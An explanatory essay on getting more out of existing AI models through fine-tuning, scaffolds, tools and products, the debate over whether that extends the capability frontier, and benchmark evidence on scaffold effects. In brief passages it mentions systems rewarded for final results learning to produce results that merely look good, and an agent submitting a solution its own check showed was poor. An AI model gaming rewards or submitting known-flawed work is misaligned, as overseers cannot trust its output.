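# Making existing AI models more useful without extending the capability frontier

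## What counts as improving a model without extending the frontier?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can train a new and more capable model, or they can get more out of an existing one. They can train the existing model further on a small amount of specialised data, write software that lets it use tools, or build products that make it easy for ordinary people to use. Some people hold that this work brings large benefits and little new danger because it doesn't involve training a model beyond the capability frontier, which is the level of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Judging that claim requires being clear about what a model is, because some of these improvements change the model itself and others change only the software around it.

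A model is a trained neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that expresses its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed, and anyone with a copy of them can run the same model.

Pre-training, the main part of training, exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material and produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Post-training then refines the base model, usually with far less computation. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model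 on a comparatively small amount of data for some purpose or domain. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good answers, and training shifts the model's weights towards reproducing them. In reinforcement learning (RL), a person or a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

### One coding assistant in four stages

Suppose a programmer has a function that computes invoice totals and is sometimes off by a cent. She pastes it into a chat window and asks a language model for a fix. Her message, plus any standing instructions the chat software adds, is the prompt. The model produces a plausible correction from that text alone. It cannot run the code, so any mistake in the correction shows up only when she runs it herself. She may get a better answer if she adds her firm's rounding rules or asks for step-by-step reasoning,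 though neither changes the model's weights.

Next the firm gives the same model a test loop and a terminal, the text window in which programmers run commands. A program passes the model's commands to the terminal, adds the output to the prompt, runs the firm's tests, and repeats until the tests pass or a budget runs out. Such a program is called a scaffold or, in many papers from 2026, a harness. A reusable scaffold that works with different models is an agent framework. The weights still have not changed, but the model now gets more information, such as which test failed and on which invoice, and more attempts.

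The firm now has a better system, meaning the model together with the software, tools and instructions around it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the common shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness", and engineers at Anthropic point out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both parts together. How much the harness, or scaffold, contributes varies widely. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed how a harness handled a tight limit on text, which raised the number of coding tasks completely solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, the choice among three scaffolds accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in success.

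Then the firm fine-tunes the model on its own code, which does change the weights. The model now writes calls to the firm's invoicing library without a reminder in the prompt, and it follows the firm's conventions. Strictly speaking, this is a new model, but nearly all of its general ability comes from the old one. This kind of improvement is usually called a post-training enhancement, a term that covers any improvement made after the main training at a small fraction of its cost, including scaffolds and better prompts. Researchers sometimes express the size of the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training computation to get the same result.

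Finally, the firm sells the assistant as a service. This is productization, which means turning a model into something people can easily use and buy. The launch changes the number of users and the firm's income, but it need not change the weights or the scaffold. Similarly, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters.

In practice, selling a model and training it can overlap. Cursor, which makes a code editor, sells a coding model called Composer and continues to fine-tune it, using customers' interactions as a training signal. Cursor says it releases improved versions of the weights several times a day.

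### Three meanings of "frontier"

In discussions of such projects, "frontier" can refer to the best weights, the best system, or the strongest ability in wide use.

The best weights are those of whichever trained network performs best under equal test conditions. Neither a scaffold nor a sale can move this frontier. Fine-tuning can, if it makes the world's strongest model better in general, and this is common at the large companies. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* includes a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. A developer that only post-trains an existing model may therefore still move the frontier. The invoicing firm does not, because stronger models already exist elsewhere.

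The system frontier, meaning the most capable combination of model and scaffold, can advance without a change to any model's weights. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. The first harness let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The second preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second, which was also cheaper to run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had found a few weeks earlier with a previous model. On such a benchmark, a claim about a model's capability means little unless it specifies the harness.

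The strongest ability in wide use depends on access, price and habit, and can lag far behind the best system. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compares subscribers on the same paid plan and finds that a power user, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as much of what it terms "thinking capabilities" as the median user. The average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as much. These figures measure use rather than benefit, and OpenAI has an interest in people using its product more. Still, they suggest an overhang, meaning untapped ability that a little more effort could quickly release.

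In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation can quickly widen access to advanced abilities, but it cannot directly improve the best models because it needs a stronger teacher.

Cursor's Composer is a real counterpart to the invoicing assistant. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had published, and trained it further for programming. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tools that let the model read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web. Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a terminal, Cursor reports 69.3% for Composer 2.5, 69.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and 82.7% for OpenAI's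 GPT-5.5, so by that measure Composer 2.5 did not extend the frontier. But Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists a price of $0.50 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $2.50 per million of output, which the company advertises as a fraction of the frontier price. If the scores carry over to ordinary work, programming ability close to that of a leading model became available to many more people.

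If the invoicing firm's test loop outperformed every other coding system, the firm would extend the system frontier with a mediocre model. Selling the service would also raise the level of ability in wide use. An assurance that nobody trained stronger weights therefore doesn't rule out either change.

### Eliciting an ability or creating one

People who claim that work on existing models is safe often assume that the models already have the abilities and the work only brings them out. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, scaffolding or light fine-tuning. A latent capability is one the model has but does not show in ordinary use or in the tests run so far. The Interconnects essay compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine, spend the year working on aerodynamics and systems, and improve the car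 more during the season than by changing the chassis. Its example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average evaluation score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, with most of the pre-training unchanged.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a test for whether a model already had an ability before training. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour the base model could already produce more frequent, and creates one if it expands the range of behaviour the model can reach. In their view, the training method doesn't determine which of these has happened, since supervised examples can carry new information and RL can merely amplify existing behaviour.

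Their argument starts from a standard form of RL, in which the developer rewards good responses and also penalises the model for drifting away from the base model. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives response y to some prompt, R(y) the reward for that response, and β the strength of the penalty. The best distribution under this objective is

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies each existing probability by a factor that depends on the reward. The factor can be very large. Suppose the base model produces one correct invoice fix for every thousand wrong ones, a correct fix earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With β at 0.2, the odds of a correct fix rise about 148-fold, and the success rate goes from 0.1% to about 13%. With β at 0.1 they rise about 22,000-fold and the success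 rate reaches about 96%. On a benchmark this would look like the sudden arrival of a new skill, yet every correct answer was one that the base model already gave now and then. If p₀ is zero, no multiplier helps.

In practice a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text, so "possible in principle" would make everything elicitation. Li and Liu therefore use what they call accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They distinguish four situations, which the invoice example can illustrate:

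- In *demonstration-covered elicitation* the model already writes working code, and training makes it keep to the firm's format.
- In *tail reweighting* it finds the rounding error once in two hundred attempts, and training makes that success routine.
- In *barrier-crossing discovery* the fix depends on a long chain of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling never completes it. Progress then needs search, tools, or rewards for intermediate steps.
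- In the *unsupported* case the fix depends on something entirely outside the model's reach, such as an undocumented file format, and new information has to come from somewhere.

The practical way to check whether training elicited an ability or created it is to give the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the base model solves a problem within, say, 64 attempts, then later training that makes it succeed on the first attempt has probably elicited the ability. Li and Liu accept that the answer depends on the number of attempts allowed. An ability that counts as created at 64 attempts may count as elicited at 10,000.

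By this test, whether a change is to the model's weights or to its scaffold is also a poor guide to whether it adds a new ability. The terminal left the weights unchanged but supplied test results that no number of repeated prompts in the chat window could have, and Li and Liu list tool use and interaction among the things that expand reach. Fine-tuning on house style changed the weights but may not have expanded reach at all.

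### Why heavy reinforcement learning blurs the line

A short RL run tends to bring out abilities the model already has. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the early gain in a related model came from putting answers in the format the grader expected. But after 2,000 further training steps, accuracy under a grader that ignored formatting rose from 30% to 41%, which Du and colleagues consider a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

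Longer or more elaborate training can do more, for a reason the formula above does not show. Suppose a repair takes five steps and the model gets each one right one time in a hundred. The whole repair then succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier tasks raises the success rate on each step to one in two, the whole repair succeeds once in 32 attempts. Each stage of training only reweights what the model could already produce, but together the stages create an ability that nobody could, in practice, have sampled from the original model.

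Experiments on mathematics give this some support. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examined problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During RL, some of them became solvable, while other problems stopped being solvable. RL learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because all the rewards are equal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by adding a little guidance from a teacher model on selected problems near the edge of the model's ability. The guidance produced some successes, which RL could then reinforce. By Li and Liu's criterion, this is creation, with the new information coming from the teacher.

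For agents, the evidence that RL extends the frontier is suggestive but thin. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to answer questions with a search tool, then gave it 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of search per attempt. They tested it on 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as the nationality of the director of a given film. The trained agent solved five that the base model never solved, and failed on one that the base model had solved. They conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do. But on mathematics problems without the tool, which they included as a control, three problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable, so a net gain of four on the search questions is not far above the noise. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training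 questions reduced the number of solvable search problems from 77 to 73.

Claims about RL at commercial scale are stronger and harder to check. Cursor found that Composer 2 improved both on average and in its best result over several attempts, and concluded that RL was "not merely reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths". But Cursor ran the evaluation itself, and a finite number of attempts cannot rule out very rare successes in the starting model. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, likewise claims that scaling up RL lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of computation at the time of use. It attributes much of this to the model learning to use longer outputs productively, including longer sequences of tool calls.

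Adding to a finished model can also take a large amount of computation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports an estimate by Cursor employee Lee Robinson that the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training, with Cursor doing the rest. For Composer 2.5, the company states that 85% of the computation went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% is the training of the base, Cursor used more than five times as much computation on the additions as Moonshot used on the base. That is far outside the definition of a post-training enhancement, even though Cursor, like the invoicing firm, began with weights that someone else had trained.

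## What is the argument that this is safe, and who has made it?

The case for working on existing models has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the value of current models is still unrealised.
2. Deployment work, meaning fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and products, realises that value.
3. Catastrophic danger comes mainly from models stronger than today's.
4. Deployment work does not produce stronger models.
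5. Therefore deployment work brings benefit without catastrophic danger.

Premise 4 can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the people doing deployment work don't themselves train a stronger model, which is usually true and easy to check. On the causal reading, their work doesn't lead anyone else to train a stronger model sooner. The conclusion depends on the causal reading, which is much harder to establish.

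The conclusion also has a strong version, that deployment work adds no catastrophic danger, and a weak version, that it adds less danger per unit of benefit than training a stronger model does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deployment project brings 10 units of benefit and 1 of risk, while a new frontier model brings 50 and 20. The weak claim holds, because the project carries 0.1 units of risk per unit of benefit and the model carries 0.4, but the strong claim fails because the project still adds some risk. Thirty such projects would carry more total risk than the new model, and if the model gets trained anyway, each project's risk is added to the model's 20. The weak claim is therefore most useful to someone who is actually choosing between the two, such as an engineer deciding where to work.

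A general form of the view appeared in the debate over calls to halt AI development. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* discussed the benefits a moratorium would delay, such as cures for cancer. A commenter replied that an "amazing future" doesn't require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that there is a middle ground between fully committing to AGI and stopping altogether. The comment supports something like premise 1, but a future without AGI might still need models well beyond today's.

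### Building on models that others train

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made a case for building applications. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends speeding up tools that could help humanity avoid catastrophe, such as forecasting systems and datasets for automating safety research. It notes that people can often do this on their own initiative, whereas delaying dangerous capabilities may need wide agreement. In *Expanding EA's AI builder community*, an application builder in the effective altruism (EA) movement recalls being struck by Forethought's suggestion that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools.

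Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) addresses the concern that this work could bring powerful AI closer. An automated negotiation tool is peripheral to core AI progress, so it can affect the pace in only two ways. It may speed progress up by adding to hype and investment, and it may slow progress down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. It does not say the same of tools that automate research, since automating one field may help to automate others. For those tools, it would weigh the benefit of having them earlier against the harm of having less time to prepare.

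Forethought defends the strong claim, or something close to it, for some applications and the weak claim for others. It doesn't assume that models will stop improving, and part of its plan is to have tools ready to use as soon as better models can support them.

The appendices also contain an objection to premise 2. If the market would soon have built the same tool, a well-meaning builder adds little. Better models may also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought's answer is to choose tools the market neglects, or moments when even a short head start matters. By the same reasoning, a tool that would have arrived next month anyway can't have sped up AI progress by much.

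### Ought's case for Elicit

Ought, a non-profit machine learning laboratory, built a research assistant called Elicit and argued that building it was safety work. Elicit began with literature reviews. Ought's *Elicit*, a plan from spring 2022, describes premises 1 and 2 in practice. Ought gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the abstract of a paper and asked it to answer a researcher's question in one sentence. The abstract contained all the information needed, but with only a few examples in its prompt, the model often gave irrelevant answers or made things up. Ought called this "capable but unaligned". Fine-tuning made the answers more relevant, but at first the model fabricated more. Further rounds of fine-tuning on better data reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which Ought still considered unacceptable.

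Ought's safety argument was about how it combined models. It preferred to supervise the process by which a system reaches a result, because a system trained end to end and rewarded for final results may learn to produce results that merely look good. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, Elicit might ask a series of small questions, such as whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. Small models can answer these, and people can check each step. Ought hoped that other developers would adopt the method because it worked well, and that this would steer the field away from large, opaque models.

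In a public question session in August 2022, one participant asked Ought "why do you think this won't kill us all?" and suggested that Elicit might be safe because it only gave advice. Ought did not accept that defence for the long run, since with AGI there is little difference between giving advice and taking action. On misuse, Ought said it could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit.

Another reader had asked that April whether Elicit might speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Ought replied that it expected a net reduction in existential risk even if Elicit made a "non-zero contribution to ML capabilities". It reasoned that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up capabilities research, Elicit would also be very useful for safety research. Ought thereby gave up the strong claim and defended a position close to the weak one, with reduced risk as the benefit.

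This reasoning works only if the tool serves both fields about equally well. One user reported that Elicit felt far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the alignment literature was on two web forums that Elicit did not seem to cover. One user's experience is weak evidence, but Ought itself said it was not yet supporting safety research very well.

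Ought also planned for stronger models. In *AI safety needs great product builders* (2022), it hoped they would leave its product work "super-charged" rather than obsolete. It also described a plan to record thousands of results from an expensive chain of model calls and train a new model on them to replace the chain. A scaffold built around existing models would then supply training data for another model, though not necessarily one at the frontier.

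The need for money also changed the project. In April 2022 Ought wrote that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. Seventeen months later it spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought (2023) wrote that this would let Elicit raise money and grow, and that it may be important to keep AI's ability to help people reason as advanced as "technologically feasible at any moment in time". The decision came from an independent three-member board that included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has defended work on language-model agents. Elicit announced $9 million in funding and more than 200,000 users a month, up from about 1,500 in early 2022, and said some of them worked at OpenAI. That doesn't show what OpenAI's staff used the tool for, but at least one frontier developer had found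 it useful.

Elicit kept Ought's technical argument and still says it favours transparent systems made of "bounded components" over large black-box models. It also plans to coordinate "millions of AI workers", so it does not expect a system built from bounded components to be modest.

### Anthropic and the frontier

A laboratory that trains large models can't rely on premise 4 as it stands. It can make the related argument that its models add little danger as long as they are no stronger than those competitors have already released. In Anthropic's early years, many people concerned with AI safety believed the company had a policy of staying within that limit.

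Anthropic never published a pledge not to extend the capability frontier. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large ones. It also warns that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. But it did not commit to any limit on what it would build or release.

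Amodei, the chief executive, went somewhat further in interviews. He said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than those of other organisations. He wanted to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration, but had done a lot "to stay on the frontier" after it happened.

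The evidence for a firmer promise is hearsay. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's comment is no longer online, so the public record is what others remember of it. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. A commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* reported hearing from an unnamed employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front, to avoid accelerating a race.

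These accounts differ on whether Anthropic could train models beyond the frontier. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would train models at or even beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. Under that policy, Anthropic could build the most capable model in existence without giving the public access to anything more capable than it already had. The unnamed employee's version appears to rule out leading at all.

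The dispute intensified in March 2024, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 family. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* contrasted the reported assurance to Moskovitz with Anthropic's announcement that the family "sets new industry benchmarks" and that its largest model, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. Critics thought Anthropic had either exaggerated in the announcement or abandoned its earlier stance. Defenders replied that Claude 3 was not much better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year before, except on a test of graduate-level science questions, and that it did worse than a later version of GPT-4. On that view, Claude 3 did not "meaningfully" advance the frontier, despite Anthropic's marketing.

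People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever committed to restraint. One employee said that before he joined, he never had the impression that Anthropic would refrain from advancing the state of the art. Others reportedly described restraint as a de facto priority at the time, not a commitment. Some pointed to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied scaling models to the safeguards in place and set no limit relative to competitors. Critics answered that Anthropic had never announced that the policy replaced an earlier stance. They also cited a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Branwen thought the pitch could be consistent with restraint, because a company can hold a lead without releasing its best model. Others doubted that anyone would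 raise billions of dollars on such a plan.

Anthropic's leaders probably did express an intention not to lead, since several people separately came away with much the same message. It is impossible to tell from recollections whether the leaders meant it as a promise. In any case, Anthropic's later releases have routinely advanced the frontier. An assurance that depends on a company staying slightly behind its rivals is weak if the company never writes it down, especially since a close follower can push the leader to move faster.

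### Which premises the objections attack

Current models may have dangerous latent capabilities, which counts against premise 3 because a better scaffold may bring them out without a stronger model. Premise 1 makes this objection harder to dismiss, because anyone who believes current models have a great deal of untapped useful ability needs a reason to think that little of it is dangerous.

Most other objections deny premise 4 when it is read as a causal claim. Product revenue, including the fees application builders pay to use someone else's model, may fund larger training runs. A successful product may set off a race among developers. Existing models may help researchers build their successors. The objection about transfer is slightly different. An agent framework that also works with the next model makes the resulting system more capable as soon as that model is available, so premise 4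 may be true of models but false of systems.

How much these effects matter depends on whether deployment work gives progress a one-off gain or makes it permanently faster. Conjecture, an AI safety company, warns in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that small early gains can have large effects later because progress is roughly exponential until a research direction runs out. It also rejects the reply that someone else would have made the same discovery anyway. But exponential growth alone does not make the effect of a one-off gain large. If capability grows as e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t is time, a one-off gain of a fraction ε brings every later milestone forward by ln(1 + ε)/g. If capability doubles every six months, a one-off gain of 10% brings each milestone forward by about 25 days. A lasting 10% increase in the growth rate would bring a milestone five years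 away forward by about five and a half months.

Conjecture's warning is therefore most serious for work that raises the growth rate. Work could do this through revenue, racing or the use of AI in AI research. A negotiation tool with a few thousand users probably has little effect on the growth rate, but a popular coding assistant that AI laboratories also use could raise it in all three ways.

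## How do scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning raise performance, and by how much?

The benefits and harms of deployment work depend on how much it improves what a system can do. Measured improvements range from no detectable gain to the same accuracy at a hundredth of the price. Much of this variation comes from the baseline researchers choose, since a scaffold has less room to improve on a simple loop with a few good tools than on a bare chat window.

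### How a scaffold helps a model

The basic scaffold for an agent is ReAct, a loop like the invoicing firm's. The model reasons briefly, takes one action and receives the result before choosing the next action. If it uses the wrong file name, it gets an error message and can correct the name in its next action.

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, also uses a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each action, Triframe calls the same model with different instructions to fill three roles. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe then executes only the highest-rated one. This should help when a model recognises a good action more reliably than it produces one, but each step requires several model calls.

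The adviser, actors and raters are subagents, separate runs of a model that each handle part of a task and return a result. The main agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, can start subagents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. A subagent might read fifty files and return one paragraph, which saves space in the main agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that a search subagent added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models on SWE-bench Pro, a test of work on real software projects. The gain is small, but it was enough to reverse the order of two models, since the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart under a common scaffold.

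Long tasks eventually fill the context window, so the scaffold can keep only some of the history. OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games and found two problems in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh at each turn, with less and less of its history to go on. OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. In OpenAI's own test on the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

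Scaffolds can also supply rules and checks that a model would otherwise neglect. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into the agent's role, working process, tools and memory, and shows how records of past runs can be used to find changes to each. On SWE-bench, an older test of fixing bugs in open-source software, agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%, although the model was no better at programming. A more complex scaffold isn't always better, though. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* also lists a case from the software company Vercel, in which cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

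Another method is to sample many answers and choose one. The scaffold may take the most common answer, run each candidate program against tests, or use a second model, called a verifier, to score the candidates. Extra samples help only if the correct answer is among them and the scaffold can identify it. Programming suits this method because tests can reject bad answers automatically, which isn't possible for essays.

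Domain fine-tuning, like the invoicing firm's training on its own code, changes the weights instead. A model can write some of the training examples. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) covers a method in which models write programming puzzles with solutions, a program runs the solutions, and the developer fine-tunes on the correct ones. Without the automatic check, the model would also be trained on incorrect solutions. Fine-tuning can also teach a model when to call a calculator or a search engine. Unlike repeated sampling, fine-tuning need not make each answer more expensive.

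### Compute-equivalent gain

These improvements are hard to compare directly. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore express each one as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches some level of performance, and an enhancement lifts it to a higher level. Let C′ be the computation that a developer would need to reach the higher level without the enhancement, assuming efficient training in both cases. Then

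compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

In a toy example, every tenfold increase in training computation adds 20 points to a benchmark score, and a search tool raises a model's score from 50 to 64. Adding those 14 points through training would take 10^(14/20), or about 5, times the original computation, so the tool's gain is about 5.

The result depends heavily on how much extra training helps with the task. If ten times as much training added only 10 points, the same search tool would have a gain of 10^(14/10), or about 25. A large figure can therefore mean either that the enhancement is powerful or that more training does little to improve that score. The most extreme example in the survey is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language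 tests.

The survey covers five types of enhancement. The table gives one example of each, with its running cost as a multiple of the unenhanced model's.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
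| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent scaffold, on a coding test | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier choosing among 100 answers to a mathematics problem | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles written and solved by models | over 22 | about 0.04% | unchanged |

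Epoch AI's summary of *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports a typical gain of 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. The one-time cost was always under 10% of the pre-training cost and often under 0.1%. Running costs usually stayed the same but sometimes rose to about 100 times the original, or 200 times for the verifier.

The survey shows that large improvements could require little computation, but the individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so they recorded a gain of more than 20-fold. They did not count human labour. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, because two enhancements may correct the same errors, and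 the survey leaves open how large the combined gain could be.

These figures are also out of date. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models during post-training, so current models already include much of the 2023 gain. Some fine-tuning, such as that for Cursor's Composer 2.5, now exceeds the survey's cost estimates.

### When a more elaborate scaffold adds nothing

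METR tested whether specialised coding products give agents a longer time horizon than its own general scaffolds do. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in its ReAct scaffold and in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in its Triframe scaffold and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. It then bootstrapped the results, drawing many random resamples to see whether any difference could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about what would be expected if neither were better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant.

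People normally use these products interactively, whereas METR's tasks have no user to check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs with a short report offering further help. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan and submitted its solution even though the last step had shown it was poor. A token shortage does not seem to explain the result, since quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate. METR acknowledges that its adaptations of the two products were rough and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better. The test covers only two models, but it is good evidence that a polished commercial product does not automatically let an agent finish longer tasks alone.

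Other coding tests also found little or no clear gain from fuller scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports published scores for Opus 4.5 of 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% with the much fuller OpenHands. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests, using mini-SWE-agent and three fuller scaffolds. The fuller scaffold did clearly worse than mini-SWE-agent in five of the twelve comparisons and clearly better in none. The conditions were not identical, because the fuller scaffolds could not enforce the same limit on total tool time.

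All of these comparisons start from a competent scaffold. They show that a sophisticated loop may add little to a simple one, but they don't measure how much the simple loop adds to a model that can't run code. The invoicing firm may well have seen its big improvement when the model first got a terminal. Replacing the firm's short script with a commercial product could make much less difference.

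### When the scaffold matters a great deal

The harness also accounts for the gap on ARC-AGI-3 between GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness and its 99.9% in the one that preserved its reasoning. When ARC Prize set the model's reasoning before acting to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the harness built around OpenAI's features, well above its best score in the standard one. These percentages measure how efficiently the model plays compared with people, not the share of games it solved.

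It is debatable whether the second harness adds to Astra's abilities or only removes a handicap. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes it puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark. Either harness can give a fair comparison if both models use the same one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had repeated in its own launch coverage. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the standard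 harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

Scaffolds also made a large difference on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered the hypotheses and then ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that wrote a complete plan before acting, and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduced the difference to 14 points. The difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

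The 28-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of planning. ReAct scored lowest, but it used a web browser tool while the other two scaffolds used web search, so either the difference in planning or the difference in tools could explain the gap. Starace also left the models' built-in reasoning switched off, which may have made the planning scaffolds more helpful than they would be in normal use. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a score from one scaffold can seriously understate what a model could do in another.

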